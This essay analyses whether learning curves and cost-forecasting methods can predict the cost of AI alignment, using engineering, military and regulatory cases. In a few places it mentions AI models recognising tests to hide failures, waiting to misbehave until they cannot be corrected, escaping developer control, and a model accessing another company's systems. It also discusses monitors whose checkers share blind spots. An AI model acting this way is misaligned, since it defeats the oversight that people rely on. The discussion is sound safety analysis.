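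Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, also consider how much engineers must adapt a technology to each place or customer. They reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies and sorted the technologies by design complexity (simple, design-intensive or complex) and need for customization (standardized, mass-customized or fully customized). Mass-customized technologies have a common core with local variations.

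The two scales make a grid of nine boxes, which Malhotra and Schmidt group into three types:

- **Type 1** is both simple and standardized, like a solar panel or an LED, and gets cheaper fastest.
- **Type 2** is design-intensive, mass-customized or both. Wind turbines and rooftop solar systems are examples.
- **Type 3** is complex, fully customized or both. It includes nuclear plants, carbon capture and the insulation of existing buildings.

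In Roberts's interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt judged a technology's complexity by whether changing one component means changing many others, and whether you know how. A phone accepts a larger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may eventually fall apart. Complex technologies are also hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020). Engineers therefore have to learn from full-sized plants, and may wait years for the next one before they can try an improvement. With customized technologies, much of what they learn at one site is useless at another.

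Small size should help for a similar reason. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* (Wilson, 2023) argues that costs fall faster for small, modular products than for large, indivisible ones. But the MX unit was only the size of a basketball, so small size does little to lower the cost of a product that hardly anyone buys.

A product with a simple design can still be complicated to manufacture. Schmidt told Roberts that a solar panel gets cheaper partly because making it takes hundreds of steps, each of which someone can improve, whereas making a stone axe takes about five. Chips, too, are standard products made by a complicated process, and better control of that process raised the share of chips that worked.

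Most cases in the table roughly fit the typology. Costs fell by more than 20% with each doubling of cumulative production for chips and laser kits, and by 4% to 13% for scrubbers and car equipment, while American reactors got more expensive. JDAM is an exception because its price barely fell even though it is a standardized kit. South Korea's reactors did better on cost than the typology predicts, which suggests that a country can partly overcome complexity by repeating one design.

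This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Malhotra and Schmidt developed the typology to explain learning rates they already knew. Placing a product on the grid also requires judgement, although they were working on a way to measure complexity from patent text. Schmidt thought the grid could be used to distinguish a learning rate of 10% to 12% from one of 20% to 25%, but not 12% from 15%.

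Malhotra also warned against standardizing too early, since a standard can shut out a better design. The Air Force avoided this by testing two laser-guided bombs before writing a detailed requirement.

### Cheaper inputs, competition and committed buyers

Several of the savings came from other industries. Laser kits used transistors and early chips, JDAM used industrial-grade electronics, and software proofs became cheap because of AI models that companies had built for other purposes. A buyer can benefit from this only if the requirement allows ordinary parts. The MX unit needed electronics that could survive nuclear radiation, which few other customers wanted. Buyers who depend on outside inputs also risk price increases, as scrubber buyers found when the price of nickel tripled. Outside help was useful but not necessary, since scrubbers had become cheaper mainly through work on scrubbers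 themselves.

Competition preceded price cuts in every weapons programme in the table. The Air Force compared rival laser-guided bombs and rival JDAM designs, the Army did the same for Excalibur, and the MX unit got cheaper as a second manufacturer entered. JDAM's price stopped falling after the competition ended. Chip buyers also insisted on second suppliers. Nuclear power does not fit the pattern, because South Korea cut costs with a state-owned utility, while costs rose most steeply in the United States, which had dozens of utilities and construction firms. Competition may also lower a price by reducing the supplier's profit, which cannot continue indefinitely. Price ceilings alone have a poor record, and only two of twelve Pentagon programmes that used them were fully successful at controlling cost growth.

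Someone also has to be willing or obliged to pay. Carbon capture had few such buyers and shows no fall in cost. The law required scrubbers, and militaries bought laser kits because they destroyed more targets for the money. Steady demand seems to matter more than where the demand comes from. Legal requirements can raise costs at first, as they did for early American scrubbers, which became up to five times as expensive according to Yeh and Rubin. Committed buyers are not enough to bring costs down, since the MX unit and the French reactors had them too.

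### What sustained research adds

Rosenblatt's argument depends on research as well as production. The standard way to separate them is a two-factor learning curve, which adds research to Wright's formula:

y = a·x^(−b)·R^(−c)

As before, y is the cost of a unit and x is cumulative production. R is cumulative spending on research, and b and c set how much x and R, respectively, lower the cost.

Yeh and Rubin describe a study by the economist Tooraj Jamasb that applied this method to twelve ways of generating electricity, using British data from 1980 to 2001. Research generally lowered costs more than installation did, for both mature and new technologies. More spending on one could hardly make up for less of the other. The Environmental Defense Fund summarises work from Jessika Trancik's laboratory that also found research can keep lowering costs long after a product reaches the market.

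These estimates are fragile. Companies rarely disclose their research spending, so Jamasb had to estimate part of it indirectly. Analysts must also assume how quickly old research loses its value. More seriously, research and production tend to grow together, partly because higher sales pay for more research, so it is hard to separate their effects on cost.

Suppose that production and research both double every two years, and that cost falls by 20% over the same period. The data would fit equally well whether production caused the whole fall, research did, or each cut cost by about 11%. A government could not tell from these data whether doubling research alone would cut cost by nothing, by 20%, or by something in between.

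A similar problem can make production seem to lower costs when it doesn't. Suppose that a product gets 5% cheaper each year because of advances elsewhere, and that practice at making it has no effect on its cost. Demand would grow by 5% a year even at a constant price, and each 1% cut in price attracts 1% more buyers. Production then grows by about 10% a year. An analyst who compares cost with cumulative production will find a learning rate of about 29% per doubling, even though production caused none of the fall in cost. Lafond and colleagues set out the algebra behind this criticism, which comes from Nordhaus, and then describe their own attempt to avoid the problem.

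A study of American military production in the Second World War largely avoids these problems, because wartime orders depended little on price and did not grow steadily. It estimated the effects of experience and of a general trend over time in three sets of records.

| Records | Coverage | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to the general trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
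| Unit costs | 523 products, each at two dates | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | Seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

The learning rates are converted from the published coefficients. One version of the labour calculation gives the familiar 20% when the general trend is left out. The lower figures for unit costs and contract prices are a better guide to what a buyer saves, because they include materials and equipment as well as labour. Monthly output had almost no effect after accounting for experience and time, whereas in the Pentagon's missile data, doubling annual output cut cost by 10%.

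The evidence is strongest for labour. The effect of experience on contract prices was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it disappeared when Lafond and colleagues gave each branch its own trend. They also left out the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, whose prices rose. For unit costs, they had to estimate manufacturers' prewar experience, and other reasonable assumptions put the trend's share as high as about 70%. They still kept their main conclusion, a roughly even split between experience and the trend, in the version published in 2022.

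Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly research spending for each product, so they could not measure how much research contributed to falling costs. Much of that research also aimed to make weapons better rather than cheaper. Wartime factories mostly built fixed designs in huge numbers, and practice should reduce costs most under those conditions.

The engineering cases suggest that research lowers costs when someone is also building and using the product. Scrubber researchers could learn from operating plants, and they had customers who had to buy scrubbers. Carbon capture had research but few plants, and it did not get cheaper. French reactors became more expensive despite both research and construction. Proof checkers are the best example of research that lowered costs without large orders, though it took decades.

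### How far the comparison can be trusted

Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, but the table has only eleven rows. The conditions also tend to occur together, as they did in South Korea's reactor programme and for laser kits, which had all seven.

JDAM is more informative because in production it had nearly every condition except a rival supplier. The lack of a rival may explain why its price stayed flat, but the manufacturer's decision to bid a level price could also explain much of it.

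The choice of cases is another problem, because good records survive mainly where a government bought or regulated the product. Published learning rates are also biased towards success. Yeh and Rubin note that a well-known survey of 100 studies, which found rates mostly between 6% and 40%, left out studies in which prices had risen.

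## Whether cost curves can predict the cost of alignment

Rosenblatt's claim that early investment will make alignment cheaper is a forecast, and researchers have tested similar forecasts on dozens of technologies. We therefore know roughly how accurate such forecasts are when the data are good, but the data on alignment are much worse.

### How accurate past forecasts were

Hindcasting tests whether a curve could have predicted past costs. Researchers pick a year in the past, fit the curve using only earlier data, and compare its forecasts with what happened next. This is a fairer test than checking how well a curve fits all the past data, because a curve can fit costs that it could not have predicted.

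*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared formulas for forecasting the cost of 62 technologies, including aluminium, beer and transistors, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. A simple time trend, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year, did almost as well. Forecast accuracy depended far more on the technology than on the formula.

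One of the six formulas they tried combined production with time. It fitted past costs well but predicted future costs so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. Adding research spending to a learning curve could cause the same problem, since a formula with more variables can fit chance variation in the data.

Forecasts also became less accurate the further ahead they went. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

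In a later test on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues made forecasts with Wright's law using actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. The forecasts were still only slightly better than those from the time trend. The main reason is that cumulative production, the measure of experience in Wright's law, grows almost steadily over time even when yearly output doesn't. If output grows by about 10% a year, with typical swings of 10 percentage points, their formula implies that the growth of cumulative production swings by only about 2 points.

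These tests probably make forecasting look easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not become significantly cheaper. One of the 13 was nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. They used each technology's full record to decide which to drop, and a forecaster at the time would not have had that record. Lafond and colleagues built their later dataset from the remaining 53. The results therefore show how well we can predict how fast a technology gets cheaper if it does get cheaper, and we don't yet know whether alignment will.

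The errors went in both directions. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of expert opinions and cost curves for six energy technologies, in which costs fell faster than every method predicted. But Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Carbon capture also has not shown the savings that some researchers expected by 2020.

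### How to calculate the error

Lafond and colleagues also derived a formula for how wrong a learning-curve forecast is likely to be:

expected squared error = σ² × (τ + (sum of future experience steps)² ÷ sum of squared past experience steps)

The error is measured in the natural logarithm of cost. τ is the number of years ahead, and σ is the typical size of the yearly change in cost that experience doesn't explain. An experience step is one year's growth in the logarithm of cumulative production. The first term in the brackets, τ, covers new unexplained changes in cost, which add up over time. The second covers the risk that the forecaster has misjudged the learning rate.

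Suppose that cumulative production has doubled every year for five years, that cost has fallen by 20% per doubling, and that σ is 0.15, close to the value for solar panels. We want to forecast the cost after five more yearly doublings. The central forecast is 0.8⁵, or 33% of today's cost. Each step is the logarithm of 2, which cancels out of the fraction, leaving 5² ÷ 5 = 5. The expected squared error is

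0.15² × (5 + 5) = 0.225

Its square root is 0.47. Dividing and multiplying the forecast by e^0.47, or about 1.6, gives a range of 20% to 53% of today's cost. The true cost should fall within this range about two-thirds of the time, and between 13% and 85% about 95% of the time.

The table applies the same formula to two harder forecasts, with the same learning rate and σ.

| Past five years | Forecast | Central forecast | Two-thirds range |
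|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling a year | Five years, one doubling a year | 33% | 20–53% |
| One doubling a year | Ten years, one doubling a year | 11% | 5–24% |
| One doubling in total | Five years, one doubling a year | 33% | 6–181% |

The last row matters most for a proposal to expand alignment work quickly. Its central forecast is the same as in the first row, but the forecaster has seen only one doubling and is predicting the effect of five. A small error in the learning rate compounds over those five doublings, so the forecast range includes a large increase in cost.

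Even these ranges are slightly too narrow. Lafond and colleagues found that an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by a similar one. Adjusting for this effect with their average figure widens the range in the first row to 19% to 56%. Five yearly changes are also too few to measure σ reliably. Across the 51 technologies, σ ranged from about 0.02 for milk to 0.38 for computer memory chips. Their forecast errors were usually about as large as the formula predicted, so the formula is a reasonable guide for products with a steady record of improvement.

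### Forecasts of the cost of regulation

Governments often have to forecast the cost of a safety requirement before anyone has met it. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later studies of what the rules cost. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

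This may not show that safety usually turns out cheaper than people expect, because the total also depends on how many companies have to act. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to need a $1 million filter, and only 600 do. The total is 40% below the forecast, even though each filter cost what the agency predicted. Overestimates of this kind were common. For rules from the two main American agencies in the study, which regulate the environment and workplace safety, forecasts of cost per unit were often accurate, and the rest were too low about as often as too high.

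Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's 1999 draft of *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* gives examples of innovations that the forecasts missed. In 1986 nobody had a commercial way to make HFC-134a, a coolant that does not damage the ozone layer, but from 1991 most new American cars with air conditioning used it. Delay may have helped, because companies looked for alternatives during the two years the government spent preparing the rule. In another case, officials expected new smelting technologies to reduce workers' exposure to lead, but in the mid-1990s these were still not in general use, and employers relied on breathing equipment instead.

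Simpson (2011) argued in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that frequent overestimates do not prove that officials are biased. If most rules turn out slightly cheaper than forecast and a few turn out far more expensive, forecasts can be right on average even though most are too high. Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost can also mislead. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, $100 million is an unbiased forecast. But that forecast will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it, so the average ratio is 1.33, which looks like a 33% overestimate.

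Simpson, who worked at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), found usable figures for only 18 rules and no statistically significant bias in their cost forecasts. But one rule cost almost five times its forecast, and another cost about an eleventh of its forecast. Errors of this size matter more than the average error to anyone planning for a single requirement.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* reviewed 24 regulations and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined why forecasts for 13 EPA rules were wrong. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways than the EPA expected. The EPA gave too little weight to new technology in six cases, but for one fuel rule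 it was too optimistic, expecting producers to make large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, which they never did.

The draft by Harrington and colleagues also raises the question of why so many weapons and public construction projects go over budget if innovation makes rules cheaper to meet than expected. Incentives may be part of the answer. An agency and its contractor both gain from a low estimate that gets a project approved, whereas companies facing a new rule gain from a high estimate that might stop it. Cost estimates for AI call for the same caution, because a developer that opposes a requirement has a reason to exaggerate its cost, and people seeking money for alignment research have a reason to promise that costs will fall.

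### What an alignment cost curve would measure

A learning curve needs a unit of output, a measure of experience and a job that stays the same. For a guided bomb, these were a kit, the number of kits made and a required accuracy, but anyone fitting a curve to alignment would have to choose what to use for each.

A cost curve for alignment could track the cost of one aligned model, one safeguard or one screened conversation. It could measure experience by the number of models a company has released, the hours it has spent testing them or its total spending on research. The starting point is also unclear. Lafond and colleagues often lacked records of a product's early years, so they assumed that output grew at the same average rate before the records began as it did afterwards. To do the same for alignment, we would first have to decide what counts as output.

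The job is the hardest of the three to hold fixed. Researchers could measure, year by year, what it costs to make a model with GPT-3's abilities follow instructions as well as InstructGPT did in 2022. That cost has probably fallen a lot, because computing is cheaper and the methods are well known. But a developer needs to know the cost of aligning its next model, which will have new abilities.

Anthropic's filter against weapons-related requests comes closest to a usable record, since its job stayed roughly the same while the added computing fell from 23.7% to about 1%. But two figures give only one change. Lafond and colleagues estimate σ² by adding up the squared differences between the actual changes and the changes the curve predicts, then dividing by the number of changes minus one. With one change, the divisor is zero and the curve fits the data exactly, so the error can't be estimated.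 The designs Anthropic tried in between don't add usable changes, because they were steps in one redesign rather than a yearly series.

We can't settle on a learning rate for the filter either, because the rate depends on how we measure experience. If we count generations of the filter, going from one to two is a single doubling, so the 96% fall in cost gives a learning rate of 96%. If we count conversations screened, and the total grew a thousandfold, there were about ten doublings and the rate is 28%. After five more doublings, the cost would be a ten-millionth of today's at the first rate and about a fifth at the second.

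Even a reliable curve for each safeguard would not predict the total. Suppose that each safeguard gets 20% cheaper whenever experience doubles, but that developers then need 30% more of them. The total changes by a factor of

0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04

so it rises by 4%. After five doublings, each safeguard costs a third of what it did, developers need 3.7 times as many, and the total is 22% higher. It would fall only if the number of safeguards grew by less than 25% per doubling. Car safety followed this pattern, with cheaper devices and a rising total.

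The alignment tax can fall even if the total cost of safeguards rises. If the cost of safeguards rose 4% each time experience doubled, while a developer's other spending doubled, safeguards' share of the budget would fall by almost half. Forecasting the tax therefore also requires forecasting spending on AI.

Better records would make the cost of alignment easier to predict. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2023), in *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, recommend that agencies plan how to collect cost data when they adopt a rule, because the data are hard to reconstruct later. AI developers could likewise plan to record how much staff time and computing each safeguard uses in every major model, and how much delay and lost performance it causes. They could also repeat a few fixed measurements every year. Nagy and colleagues required ten unbroken years of data, which would be a long wait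 for AI, but five consistent years would allow a rough estimate of the forecast error.

### Problems solved once and problems that continue

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt offers a way to think about the total cost without assuming a learning curve. His "safety tax function" shows how much safety work a technology needs at each level of capability, and it can take several shapes.

Some problems need solving only once. Error-correcting codes, for example, add a little extra information to data sent over a noisy line so that the receiver can repair mistakes. Finding these codes took research, but using them costs little. Computer security, however, needs continual work because each advance gives attackers new ways to break in. Many problems combine the two, with a large cost while researchers look for a solution and a smaller cost that continues indefinitely.

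The figures below are invented to show how different these futures could be. They give the total safety spending needed by the time developers have spent a given amount on making AI more capable, with the tax in brackets.

| Total spent on capability | Solved once | Ongoing | A peak, then a smaller lasting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 billion (10%) | $1 billion (10%) | $1 billion (10%) |
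| $100 billion | $20 billion (20%) | $20 billion (20%) | $50 billion (50%) |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion (2%) | $400 billion (40%) | $100 billion (10%) |

In the first two columns, the tax rises from 10% to 20%, then falls to 2% in one and rises to 40% in the other. Someone with only the first two rows of data could not tell which would happen. This is a more serious problem than a wide error range, because the formula for that range assumes that costs will keep following the same process.

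Cotton-Barratt expects the cost of making AI safe to peak partway through its development. Weak AI needs little safety work, and by the time a technology is fully mature, researchers should have found efficient ways to make it safe. In between, developers have to pay for both the research and the safeguards. He tentatively places the peak when AI is somewhat more capable than people, since such systems could do great harm before researchers have learned to control them well.

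If he is right, the long-run cost matters less than how high the cost peaks and how suddenly it gets there. Companies might pay a lasting tax of 10% but refuse to pay 50% for two years, particularly if a rival isn't paying it. The required spending also depends on how much risk people will accept, so each level of risk has its own cost curve. Those curves may lie far apart when nobody knows how hard a problem is, as with alignment.

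*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe and that developers will need several layers of protection, with significant work both before and after release. At least part of the cost would then be permanent, though each layer could still get cheaper.

### How alignment compares with the engineering cases

The conditions that went with falling costs apply better to separate safeguards than to the alignment of each new model.

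| Condition | Filters and monitors | Alignment of the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed requirement | Partly, though attackers adapt | No, it grows with the model's abilities |
| Many identical units | Yes, one design checks a huge number of conversations | No, each developer trains only a few major models a year |
| Quick tests | Yes, for known kinds of attack | Only for failures that testers can recognise |
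| Separate parts | Mostly | No, training for safety can change other abilities |
| Cheaper inputs | Yes, computing and better AI | Yes, the same |
| Competition | Yes, but it can also weaken standards | The same |
| Committed buyers | Where misuse would harm the developer or its customers | Strong for usefulness, weaker for rare dangers |

A filter is like a laser guidance kit in that engineers can attach either one to an existing product, test it thousands of times and replace it without rebuilding the rest. Aligning a new model is more like designing a new fighter.

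Copying a model spreads its alignment cost across the tasks its copies complete. If a developer spends $100 million on aligning a model that completes ten billion tasks, the cost is one cent per task. This is an advantage over reactors and scrubbers, whose owners have to pay for every unit. But the developer has to spend again on the next model.

Cheaper inputs may be the most important condition. General progress in AI has already made filters and software proofs cheaper, but it also makes the models that need aligning more powerful, which can raise the standard that safeguards must meet.

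### The case for falling costs

Customers will pay for some of the work that alignment needs. A company that gives an AI agent a long task needs it to follow instructions at every step. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes only 37% of such tasks correctly. With 99.99% accuracy per step it completes 90%, and with 99.999% it completes 99%. As customers hand over longer tasks, they have more reason to pay for reliability that would once have seemed excessive, much as the Air Force paid for it in the Minuteman's electronics.

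High reliability is expensive, however. In a comment on Steven Byrnes's essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a reader who had worked for years on large cloud-computing systems wrote that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement costs far more than the last. It also means leaving out features, making changes more slowly and watching the system more closely. A learning curve could lower the price of each level of reliability while customers keep moving to more expensive levels.

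Customers also pay mainly to prevent failures that they would notice and that would harm them. An agent that deletes the wrong file loses business for its maker. A small risk that a model will help with a terrorist attack, or escape its developer's control, falls mostly on other people. Commercial demand is therefore good evidence that ordinary reliability will improve, but it gives less reason to expect protection against rare disasters. Laws or insurance requirements could create demand for that protection, as they did for scrubbers.

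AI could also do much of the alignment research, which might cut the cost faster than any past learning curve. The 2026 software proofs show that this is possible for at least some safety work.

But people still had to guide the AI closely, and automatic checks could expose its mistakes and shortcuts. Alignment research has few checks as dependable, so a persuasive but wrong result from an AI might take people a lot of time to catch. Making research cheaper lowers the total cost only if the expense of checking it is also low.

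Automation will also speed up the work of making AI more capable. Suppose developers now need to spend $10 on safety for every $100 they spend on capability. AI then makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research four times as productive. Each $100 now buys ten times as much capability, which requires ten times as much safety work. That work would have cost $100 before and now costs $25. The tax has risen from 10% to 25%, even though the same amount of safety work costs a quarter as much. If the two productivity gains were swapped, the tax would fall to 4%.

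Cotton-Barratt thinks capability research may be easier to automate at first, because it is easier to score. Researchers can check whether a model solves more problems than its predecessor, but a safety score can improve without the model becoming safer. He expects this advantage to shrink as AI gets better at judging work that has no simple score. Developers also have some control over the relative speeds of capability and safety research, because they can assign more of their automated researchers to safety.

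### The case for rising costs

As models become more capable, developers have to control more kinds of behaviour. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay observed that AI companies already write huge specifications of how a model should respond in situations such as medical questions and requests for weapons, and that these get bigger and more complicated as models improve. Old safeguards still help with new models, and the cost could grow more slowly than the industry's revenue. But if the requirements keep growing, experience with the old ones will help with a shrinking share of the work.

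Failures may also become harder to find as models get better at recognising tests. Researchers have ways to counter this, but none has a long enough record to show whether the cost of finding a hidden failure is falling.

Byrnes goes further and asks whether the methods behind reliable engineering can work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm whose staff built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and instruments for spacecraft, though he did not work on those projects himself. By his account, engineers there:

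- knew exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions;
- understood it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts;
- ran tests that produced detailed measurements, not just a pass or fail, and compared these with the predictions to find anything they had missed;
- checked every stage of construction and studied near misses.

Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs a company. The AI would be valuable because it could invent products and methods nobody had thought of, so its makers could not list the right action for each situation in advance. A bridge designer, by contrast, knows how much a bridge may sway under a given load.

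Developers cannot guarantee safety by specifying only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes argues that a capable AI could find loopholes in any list of precise prohibitions, and that if it reliably followed the spirit of the list, "don't do bad things" would be enough. But today's models mostly follow their lists, and a partial specification can still prevent common failures at a low cost.

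Other readers suggested a less ambitious goal. Developers could aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, or combine many imperfect AI systems that check one another. If three checkers each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same action only once in a million. But the rate stays at one in a hundred if they share the same blind spot, and copies of one model, or models with similar training, are likely to share many. Combining checkers could make safety much cheaper, but only if developers can show that the checkers fail in different ways, and they would have to pay for that testing too.

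The most serious objection to using a learning curve is that developers may not get to repeat the most important test. They can try an AI in a restricted environment, but Byrnes argues that this differs too much from a world where many highly capable systems act freely and could gain power that people cannot take back. He compares it to the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, since testing a bomb a tenth as powerful would not settle whether the full-sized one was safe.

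Gradual progress gives developers more to learn from than this comparison implies. Smaller failures have already led them to change their practices, as when OpenAI extended its monitoring after one of its models accessed another company's systems. Such incidents are useful if larger failures have similar causes, but less so if a more capable AI fails in a new way or waits to misbehave until people can no longer correct it. Byrnes also expects AGI to work differently from today's language models, in which case some of what developers are learning now would not transfer.

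Engineers sometimes succeed the first time. Byrnes's colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could not try the component there beforehand, but it worked because they understood it thoroughly and had tested it on the ground against heat, radiation and vibration. Byrnes thinks AI researchers are nowhere near that level of understanding. If a single failure of an AI system could be irreversible, developers would have to pay for most of that understanding before first releasing the system, and they could not estimate the cost from any production record.
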